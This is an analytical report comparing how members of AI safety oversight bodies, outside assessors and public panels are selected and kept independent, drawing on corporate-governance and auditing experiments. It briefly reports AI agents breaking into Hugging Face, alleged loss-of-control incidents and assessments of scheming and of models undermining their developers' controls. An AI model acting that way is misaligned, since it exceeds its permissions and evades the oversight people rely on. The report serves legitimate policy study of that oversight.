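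The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, NDTV Profit notes. To have the chief executive removed, it would have to persuade the directors it elected or replace them with others who would agree. This control is slow and indirect, so it is better suited to choosing a board than to settling a dispute over a model due for release next week. Trustees have some influence between elections because they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

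### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's rule for the trust lists four fields of expertise it should include, whereas OpenAI's rule for the SSC lists none. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* names the four trustees in office after an appointment in October 2026, with one of the five seats vacant. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security. Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist and former dean of science at Harvard.

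Fontaine fits easily under national security, Shah under social enterprise and Bernanke under public policy, but it is harder to say who fits under AI safety. Stubbs has written about the difficulty of reproducing research that uses AI, since a model may answer the same question differently each time, and he belongs to a group of scientists who advise the government on defence. This is relevant scientific experience, but a specialist in AI safety would normally have tested models for dangerous capabilities or studied how to control them. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The published rule lists the fields but does not state what counts as expertise in any of them, so readers cannot tell from it whether Stubbs qualifies as an expert in AI safety.

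Trustees described as "financially disinterested" may still be paid. The reporter Weinberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, wrote in August 2026 that trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and no shares. A salary is a much weaker reason than stock to favour a release, because it does not rise when a model sells well, but it is still a reason to want to keep the post. How much it affects a trustee's judgement depends on who sets the pay and who can end it, and Weinberg's report covers neither.

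### Overruling the trust

Before Anthropic's IPO, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published enough detail to show otherwise. The registration statement partly addresses this criticism. The trust is now less at risk from outside investors than from the founders and employees, who together can overrule it on thezvi's reading. Employees cast these votes through Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

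Such a power has some merit because the trustees choose their own successors, and without it nobody could correct a trust that had begun to choose directors badly. Employees are also well placed to recognise a dangerous model. But the arrangement makes the trust answerable to the people whose work its directors supervise, and most of those people own stock. The trust would be safest when founders and employees disagreed with each other, since it would then have allies in one group. If both groups wanted a release that the trust opposed, its legal independence from investors would not help it.

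When most of the founders have gone, the Class F share will disappear and, as The Standard reports, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, elected in different years to three-year terms. Companies once used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer had to wait through several elections to replace the board. Here they could keep a director who had blocked a release from losing her seat at the next annual meeting, but they would protect a careless director equally well unless the trust could still remove its own directors between elections.

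Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its share. If the share passed to a holder with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose, so their defined role would stay the same. The provisions would do less to protect the directors' independence, since the new holder could appoint directors who interpreted the purpose to suit the holder.

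### Anthropic's board committees

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee under the controlled-company exemption. According to Financial Express, she also chairs the board, and as a founder she has one of the seven votes over the Class F share. She therefore helps run the company, select board candidates and elect some of the directors, and she leads the board that supervises her. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is the lead independent director, a post that many boards create when the chair is an executive.

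Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, according to The Standard: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is a manager at Anthropic. Narasimhan has experience deciding when a product is safe enough to sell, under regulators that require evidence first. But neither man is an AI specialist, so the committee has to rely on others to explain test results. OpenAI's SSC has at least two members who could interpret such results without help, although no rule requires OpenAI to keep any members with that ability.

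The two companies also differ in the interests their overseers must serve. Anthropic's directors balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. OpenAI's directors must leave investors' financial interests out of any safety decision. Suppose a delay would cost the developer $5 billion and reduce a small risk of serious harm by an amount nobody can measure well. An Anthropic director could properly treat the $5 billion as a reason against the delay. An OpenAI director could do so only by connecting the money to the mission, perhaps by arguing that it would pay for safety research. Directors can make that argument often enough that the difference may be smaller in practice than in the written rules.

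Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's agreement with California. Its registration statement describes the arrangements to investors, who can sue over false statements in it. Such a lawsuit would compensate people who bought shares after being misled, but it would not let the public contest a poor appointment to the trust or require the trust to fill its vacancy with an AI safety specialist.

### The White House Accord

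On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It calls for an "independent committee of the board" but does not define "independent".

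Without a definition of "independent", each signatory can use its own, so committees described as independent could meet different standards. A listed company might apply its exchange's test for directors, which allows some consulting fees, or the stricter test for audit committees, which allows none. OpenAI could use the definition in its agreement with California, although that definition covers directors of the company and the SSC belongs to the Foundation.

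The accord is also voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. That person could ask a company to explain its choice of members and criticise the answer in public, which would be enough for accountability in Bovens's sense. However, a company accused of appointing an old friend of the chief executive could reply that the accord does not prohibit such appointments.

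### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers do not let a trust or nonprofit choose their directors. The binding rules on board membership at Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft are those of the stock exchanges, which do not cover the safety of AI models. The same is now true of xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk's space company SpaceX, has been listed since June 2026. A board can add a safety committee with its own rules, but it can usually change those rules without outside approval. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the accord, but Microsoft has not.

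Concentrated voting power makes the exchange rules weaker at some of these companies. Weinberg reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls more than half of its votes while owning less than 15% of its shares. He can therefore elect or defeat any director. A Meta director could pass every fixed test and still depend on the executive she supervises for her seat. On these figures, Meta also qualifies for the controlled-company exemption. SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before it went public, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes this as concentrating power in him.

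The same report gives Meta as an example of what shareholders can do under such control. For years activists tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. This suggests that an annual meeting is a poor place to hold directors to account when the chief executive holds most of the votes. It does not prove that directors chosen by other shareholders would have acted sooner, since ordinary investors might also have preferred the profits.

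Anthropic's founders have similar power over public shareholders, but seven people hold it rather than one, and it does not extend to the seats that the trust controls.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the bodies that oversee safety on the nine parts of a membership rule. "No rule" means the agreements with the attorneys general, or the accord, contain nothing on that part. "Not reported" means press accounts of Anthropic's filing mention no rule, although the full document may contain one. The last column covers only what the accord adds, so a company listed there may also have internal policies.

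The emptiest rows concern terms of office and removal, the parts of a rule that protect a member who objects.

| Part of the rule | OpenAI: SSC | Anthropic: LTBT | Anthropic: safety and risk committee | Google, Meta, xAI: committee under the accord (Microsoft has not signed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sit | Chair must be a Foundation director; number of members not set | Five trustees | Two directors at present; rule not reported | "Independent" members, undefined |
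| Who may not sit | Chair may not be a company director; no bar on other members | Anyone with a financial stake in Anthropic | Not reported | No rule beyond the word "independent" |
| What members must know | No rule | Four fields across the whole body, without a test for any of them | Not reported | No rule |
| Whose interests they serve | The mission only, on safety and security | The public mission alongside investors' interests | Investors, people affected and the public purpose | No rule; company law supplies the duty |
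| Who appoints | No rule for committee seats | The trustees themselves | Not reported for committee seats | No rule |
| For how long | No rule | Not reported | Not reported | No rule |
| Who can remove | No rule for committee seats | Not reported | The trust can remove from the board any director it elected | No rule |
| Who checks compliance | California gets notice of changes to the committee's authority | Not reported | Not reported | An overseer whom Trump said he would name |
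| What follows a breach | The California Attorney General can go to court | Not reported | Not reported | No legal consequence |

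## What the rules say for outside auditors, evaluators and public panels

Directors who oversee safety seldom test AI models themselves. Outside evaluators can bring them evidence that has not passed through management, but this works only if management does not control who the evaluators are, what they see and what they report. So far, private contracts that the developer writes or negotiates have mostly settled these points.

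OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's agreements with outside assessors. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The agreements treated as confidential the assessor's own work for OpenAI, the output of unreleased models, and the terms of the agreement itself, so an assessor who thought the terms too restrictive needed permission to disclose them publicly. Under one extract, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then newer models may have replaced the one the assessor tested.

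OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it pointed to reports by several assessors that it had cleared. A review for accuracy can catch mistakes, but it also lets the company dispute a finding before anyone else has read it.

OpenAI offered to pay every assessor, in money or in free use of its models, and some declined. No payment depended on the results, which rules out the most direct kind of influence. But OpenAI also decides whom to invite back, so an assessor may still wonder whether a harsh report will lose it the next contract.

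### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI developers in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Such evaluators, called embedded assessors, have access to a developer's internal models, records or staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them whether or not its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

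The pledges followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, investigated it with a researcher from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site, which grew to six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Assessors with months on site could read more of the evidence themselves.

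thezvi describes Anthropic's promise as one of "employee-level access", and Altman's phrase was "employee-like access". Either phrase gives outsiders a standard to judge the company by, but a loose one, since a company's lawyers and its researchers can open very different files. METR offered a more exact version in October. It wrote that evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have. A critic could check that against what a particular research team can see.

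Both phrases concern only access. They do not specify who chooses the evaluators, who pays them or what they may publish, so a developer could keep either promise while using evaluators it chose because they were unlikely to disclose what they found.

### The four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who train and use them; Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it works; and two nonprofits, METR and Transluce. The table draws on Transluce's announcement and on descriptions of the agreements in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and by thezvi.

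| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | It may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, unless it first involves the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers that one run; the scope of a second is not yet agreed |
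| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misaligned behaviour | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The assessments have different aims, and only some resemble an audit. An auditor of company accounts checks whether the company followed the rules. Apollo and METR examine whether models misbehave, which could happen even if a company followed all its own rules. thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for about eight weeks in early 2027, would come closer to doing so, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform decisions to release a model.

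The choice of subject also limits what the assessors can find. METR had asked to analyse incidents inside the company, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI the same week and that the state's Attorney General alleged the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but a study of one run will not cover most incidents that happened elsewhere, which could be a large omission if the allegation is right.

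### Who may join an assessment team

OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member before the work begins. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. All three grounds are reasonable, since someone who reads unreleased models' reasoning could do serious damage by leaking it, and an assessor who owned shares in a rival would have a reason to exaggerate her findings.

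But the company under assessment also decides whether a ground for rejecting staff applies. OpenAI's managers might see a researcher who has publicly criticised the company as a confidentiality risk, even if others would consider that person an ideal assessor. Transluce can take disagreements about its conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or directly to the SSC. It has also promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. That promise does not clearly cover rejected staff, so the public might never learn that OpenAI had turned away a critic.

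OpenAI's protocols for the four assessors also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Disclosure helps if somebody other than OpenAI reads it, since the conflict that matters most to the public is an assessor's tie to OpenAI. The value of a cooling-off period depends on its length and on whom it binds. A one-month bar on joining OpenAI would change very little, while a two-year bar would give assessors much less reason to write a favourable report in the hope of being hired. The longer bar would also discourage some good candidates from becoming assessors, because few employers can use their skills.

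An outside evaluator can have ties to a lab as an organisation, as well as through the people it sends. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo and OpenAI had previously worked together to test OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. That work gave Apollo knowledge that a newcomer would need months to acquire. But Apollo may now have to judge safeguards related to methods it helped to study, and an evaluator can be slow to see faults in an approach it has already found promising.

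thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Refusing that much money is fairly good evidence of independence. But an assessor could gain far more from a sale to the developer than from any fee, and a test modelled on the New York Stock Exchange's fixed bars would miss this. thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which may be the fairest description, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Such work is fine as long as nobody relies on it as an independent check.

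Under Transluce's agreement, neither the organisation nor its staff accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. A strict rule against fees, like the one for audit committees, would probably not need to count these as fees, because Transluce cannot use them for anything else. Without fees, the assessor must find donors to pay its staff, and an organisation without donors could not afford to take part on these terms.

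### What assessors may see and whom they may question

Transluce's staff will have six weeks inside OpenAI, starting in early December. They can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. They can also read selected internal tests, many records of earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They may bring some of their own tools. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce writes that this is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

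Apollo has more time, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

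This last promise is useful, but it concerns OpenAI's motive, which is hard to prove. Almost everything about how a company trains a leading model is valuable intellectual property. An embarrassing training record will usually qualify for protection on that ground, so OpenAI could withhold it without breaking the agreement. Apollo can still tell readers which questions it was unable to assess.

The limits on conversation matter because employees know things that company records and model tests can miss, such as which warnings their managers ignored and which monitoring system nobody trusts. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it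 won't be enough*.

An employee with something awkward to report would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge. Some still would, but others would remember that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration, and keep quiet. In Adams and Ferreira's model of boards, a chief executive likewise tells a board less if it is a tough monitor. In this case, the company can also limit what its staff tell the outside monitor.

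Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Slack messages would show assessors how staff discussed a problem before they knew an outsider would ask about it. Full access would also expose many private remarks and commercial secrets unrelated to safety, so a sensible rule might open particular channels or allow searches on a named incident.

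### What assessors may publish

The new agreements improve on the 2025 extracts in one important way, by letting assessors describe the conditions they work under. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Transluce has already published its main terms, whereas the earlier contracts kept their terms confidential.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can then tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but may not object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Readers could therefore see Apollo's conclusion that a safeguard failed without seeing the evidence, and would have to decide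 how far to trust Apollo.

Apollo cannot publish something it learned in a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for three weeks, and Apollo finds no records it can use, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report that the system was off.

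There is a fair reason for such a rule, since employees can be mistaken and a published rumour would be hard to withdraw. But it gives the company some control over facts that exist only in people's memories. Readers can at least see when the company refuses to attest. If OpenAI refused often, they would probably grow suspicious, and this may be the strongest pressure on it to confirm true facts.

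The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes decide against release because a model behaves badly. The public knows least about these models. Transluce could discover that one of them deceives its testers and be unable to say so publicly.

The SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, which may turn out to be the most useful term in the agreement. Reading findings that management has not redacted would give the committee's members more of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, but the arrangement relies on them to act on what they read. Transluce calls the SSC an independent oversight committee, although only its chair is barred from sitting on the company's board.

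### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics of the November agreements mostly welcome the assessments but object that OpenAI promised more. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". In his view, OpenAI was quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

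Both men have a grievance against the company, which is a reason for some caution. Mother Jones, also sharply critical, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the central complaint does not depend on trusting any of them, because Transluce, which agreed to the terms and has good reason to stay friendly with OpenAI, says the same about its access.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

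Transluce will document its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, so there is at least a common form for reporting them. But there is no agreed minimum level of access below which a developer should not call an assessment "embedded". Each assessor therefore negotiates alone and the terms differ, so a group that insists on Slack access can lose its place to one that does not.

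OpenAI also has a reasonable case for starting small. A few months with limited access could reveal security problems that would be far more damaging if 20 outsiders could read everything. A pilot also lets both sides learn which requests for information are useful. However, Altman did not promise a pilot. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls, and thezvi observes that the announcement did not mention the September pledge. The agreements may well satisfy the vague accord but fall short of the more specific pledge.

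Nobody can use a post by OpenAI's chief executive to compel the company to close the gap. In Bovens's terms, journalists and former employees have acted as a forum by asking for an explanation and passing judgement. The only consequence so far has been bad publicity.

### Auditors under the law

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Compulsion matters because the companies most in need of scrutiny are the least likely to volunteer. But an audit requirement does not by itself stop developers from choosing their auditor, just as listed companies still pick the firm that carries out their compulsory annual audit.

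California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits. Under this kind of scheme, a public official checks the overseer's independence and competence before it starts work, which is better than letting the developer do so. But if the state designates several organisations, developers can choose the most lenient one, which gives the organisations a reason to lower their standards. The official would need to keep monitoring those standards and be willing to withdraw a designation.

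AB 1405, as introduced in the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. The register would make auditors easier to find and complain about, but enrolment would not test the quality of their work. The register would be most useful if complaints led to investigations and auditors could be removed from it.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories agree to run their own tests and to have independent external evaluators test the models too. The evaluators need technical skill, adequate information security and expertise in the particular risk. A signatory can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the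 signatory searched for qualified evaluators early enough and could not appoint any.

The second exception reflects a real shortage, since few people can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. But a developer could also use it to avoid outside evaluation, because the developer runs the search, makes the first judgement about who is qualified, and could set the standard so high that nobody meets it. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can question that judgement afterwards. The rule would be harder to evade if the office kept a list of evaluators it considered competent, because a developer could then hardly claim that there were none.

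### Public panels

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects the panel's members, who must have up-to-date expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission must also ensure fair representation of the sexes and of different countries. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 set out the panel's working rules, and the Commission then sought 60 experts for renewable two-year terms.

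The words "any provider" make the independence requirement much broader than the stock exchanges' tests. Under those tests, a director of Alphabet can count as independent while working for another AI company, but a panel member must be independent of the whole industry. This suits a body that may have to advise on every developer, because an employee of one firm could gain from trouble at another. It also makes the pool of candidates much smaller. Many machine learning professors consult for a company, hold shares in a start-up or run a lab with industry funding, and the Act does not specify which of these ties disqualify someone or how long ago a tie must have ended.

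Panel members publish a declaration of their interests, so journalists and other experts can look for conflicts the Commission missed. Members may not take instructions from anyone in their work. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but it cannot halt a release. After an alert, the Commission can use its own powers to demand information or evaluate the model, and it may appoint outside experts for the evaluation, including panel members. This is the only arrangement considered here in which a public authority could both choose the individuals who examine a developer's model and require the developer to give them access.

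The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff are not eligible. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Assembly appointed the first 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States.

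These rules are meant to balance representation between countries rather than to keep the panel independent of industry. The cap on affiliations stops one company or university from dominating the panel, but it would allow two members from the same AI developer. This is less of a concern than it would be on a safety committee, because the UN panel summarises research for governments and has no say over any company's models. An industry scientist may also know things about current systems that her academic colleagues do not, and the other 39 members will read what she writes. If governments gave the panel a role in judging particular models, disclosure alone would not be enough.

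### Who picks the overseer

Private agreements give developers the most control over outside evaluation. OpenAI chose its four assessment organisations, approves each member of Transluce's staff and decides which employees Apollo may question without first involving the company. The EU's code requires signatories to look for an outside evaluator but lets them decide whom to appoint. A system of licensed auditors, such as SB 813 first proposed, would limit developers to auditors that someone else had approved. Only the two public panels, neither of which is based inside a developer, leave developers no choice at all.

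This creates a poor trade-off between access and independence. Reviewers need OpenAI's permission to read a model's raw reasoning in its offices, while panel members whom OpenAI could not have blocked must rely on published research or wait for the Commission to use its powers. A regulator could provide both access and independence by choosing assessors from an approved list, assigning them to developers and charging the developers for the work. OpenAI would still need to screen the assessors for security, but it could no longer reject an organisation because it expected a harsh report.

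## What experiments show

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial that they ran with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board in India. The trial tested something close to a system of assigned assessors, but for factory pollution. The researchers chose at random which plants joined the new system, so later differences between the groups are good evidence of what the change did.

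### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

This system already had detailed membership rules. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could decertify a firm for submitting inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

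But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants under the old system that disclosed a payment reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

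The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called backchecks, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backcheck readings earned about $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

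Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect checks. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants were within the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

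| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the new system still reported too many readings in this range, so some false reporting continued. But across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant, and the new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

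In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Over the whole trial, firms working under both were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant the researchers had assigned to them than at a plant that had hired them. The comparison is within the same firm, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the difference. The result fits the prediction that overseers with identical credentials behave differently depending on who appoints them, although these firms also faced different pay and checks at the two kinds of plant.

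### Why the parts of the package cannot be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, and had too few plants to test each alone. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, the threat of backchecks has to outweigh the business that a reputation for leniency brings in. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

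The other parts of the new system started together, but the bonus for accuracy began later. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the evidence is weaker than the rest because something else could have changed at the start of that year. Reporting had already improved in the first year, before the bonus existed.

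### From honest reports to cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

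The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them remained over the limit. These plants were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants reduced pollution where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. Better assessors of AI models would probably have a similarly limited effect on developers if nobody could act on their findings.

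The study's most direct lesson for AI is that, under the old system, rules on degrees, experience and rotation did not stop auditors from writing what a paying client wanted. The problem may be smaller in AI. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports that the regulator barely read, whereas AI evaluators such as METR publish some of their work under their own names and would lose a great deal if someone caught them inventing a result.

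The remedy is harder to transfer to AI oversight. A backcheck requires a second team that can measure the same thing. In Gujarat, the college staff sampled the same pollutant at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks. A second team could also rerun a test of whether an AI model helps users make a weapon. But it could not measure whether a developer's overall case for releasing the model is sound, and a mistake about that might only become apparent after release.

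Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year, whereas OpenAI's four embedded assessors each study something different. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client takes a long time to understand, and these longer terms would suit audits of AI developers.

### Who hires and fires the auditor

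Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, ran a laboratory experiment that varied who could hire and fire the auditor. They could measure violations of independence directly, which is rarely possible in real audits. Their results suggest that auditors commit fewer violations when investors, rather than managers, hire and fire them.

Investors lose money if a company's accounts are false, so they want an honest auditor. But an honest AI safety report could cost them money, so the same reasoning favours a public authority over shareholders in AI oversight.

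Changing auditors regularly is a weaker reform. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) warns that compulsory rotation or tendering may not work if management still has substantial influence over the appointment. Under Gujarat's three-year limit, for example, a plant that had to drop one lenient auditor could hire another.

Rotation may not reassure outsiders much either. In an experiment with non-professional investors, *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence* found no significant difference in trust between rotating the whole audit firm and rotating only the partner in charge. The investors did expect the auditor to be more independent when the company had a strong audit committee. These findings concern perceived independence, which can differ from actual independence. In Marshall's (2015) multi-round experimental market,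 sellers at first gave too much weight to auditors' independence and expertise, then valued both less after seeing the results. The public gets much less feedback on AI overseers, so it could overrate a body with impressive members for years.

### Uninformed outsiders on laboratory boards

Directors vote as well as report, and outside directors usually know less than the managers beside them. In *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior*, Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003) tested whether such outsiders are useful. In their game, a board decides whether to accept a project. The insiders know whether the project is good or bad for the company, but they profit from accepting it either way. The outsiders, whom the researchers call watchdogs, gain only if the company does. They know only the odds that a project is good, and accepting a project would, on average, hurt the company.

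The players could exchange non-binding messages before voting. Insiders then voted for or against a project, while watchdogs voted against it or abstained. A project needed more votes for than against, so a majority of watchdogs could block any project.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem the players faced. Half of all projects are good and earn the company 10, the other half lose it 20, and the insiders gain 4 from any project the board accepts. If the watchdogs expect the insiders to recommend everything, they will block everything, because accepting every project would lose the company an average of 5 per project. Everyone then gets nothing. If the insiders recommend only good projects and the watchdogs trust them, the company averages 5 per project and the insiders average 2. But if the watchdogs trust them, the insiders can deceive them and get 4 from every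 project by recommending the bad ones too.

In laboratory experiments, most boards with a majority of watchdogs usually accepted good projects and rejected bad ones, even when the insiders could talk privately before the vote. This is better than a pessimistic reading of game theory predicts, which is that the insiders will agree to deceive and the watchdogs, foreseeing this, will reject every project. All-insider boards almost always chose the policy that served the insiders.

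The model also required a penalty on insiders when the board disagreed, to stop a single insider from breaking with the others to back a bad project. In the experiment, the penalty made little difference. This is encouraging for AI developers, because a real company could use the same penalty against an employee who disagreed with colleagues in order to tell the truth.

In a later experiment, *Board structures around the world*, the same researchers (Gillette, Noe and Rebello) had university students play out more kinds of board. When watchdogs outnumbered several insiders by one vote on a single board, 93% of sessions produced the best outcome for the company. Each added watchdog helped, but by less than the one before. Even a minority of watchdogs reduced selfish decisions, though boards with an insider majority still tended to accept bad projects.

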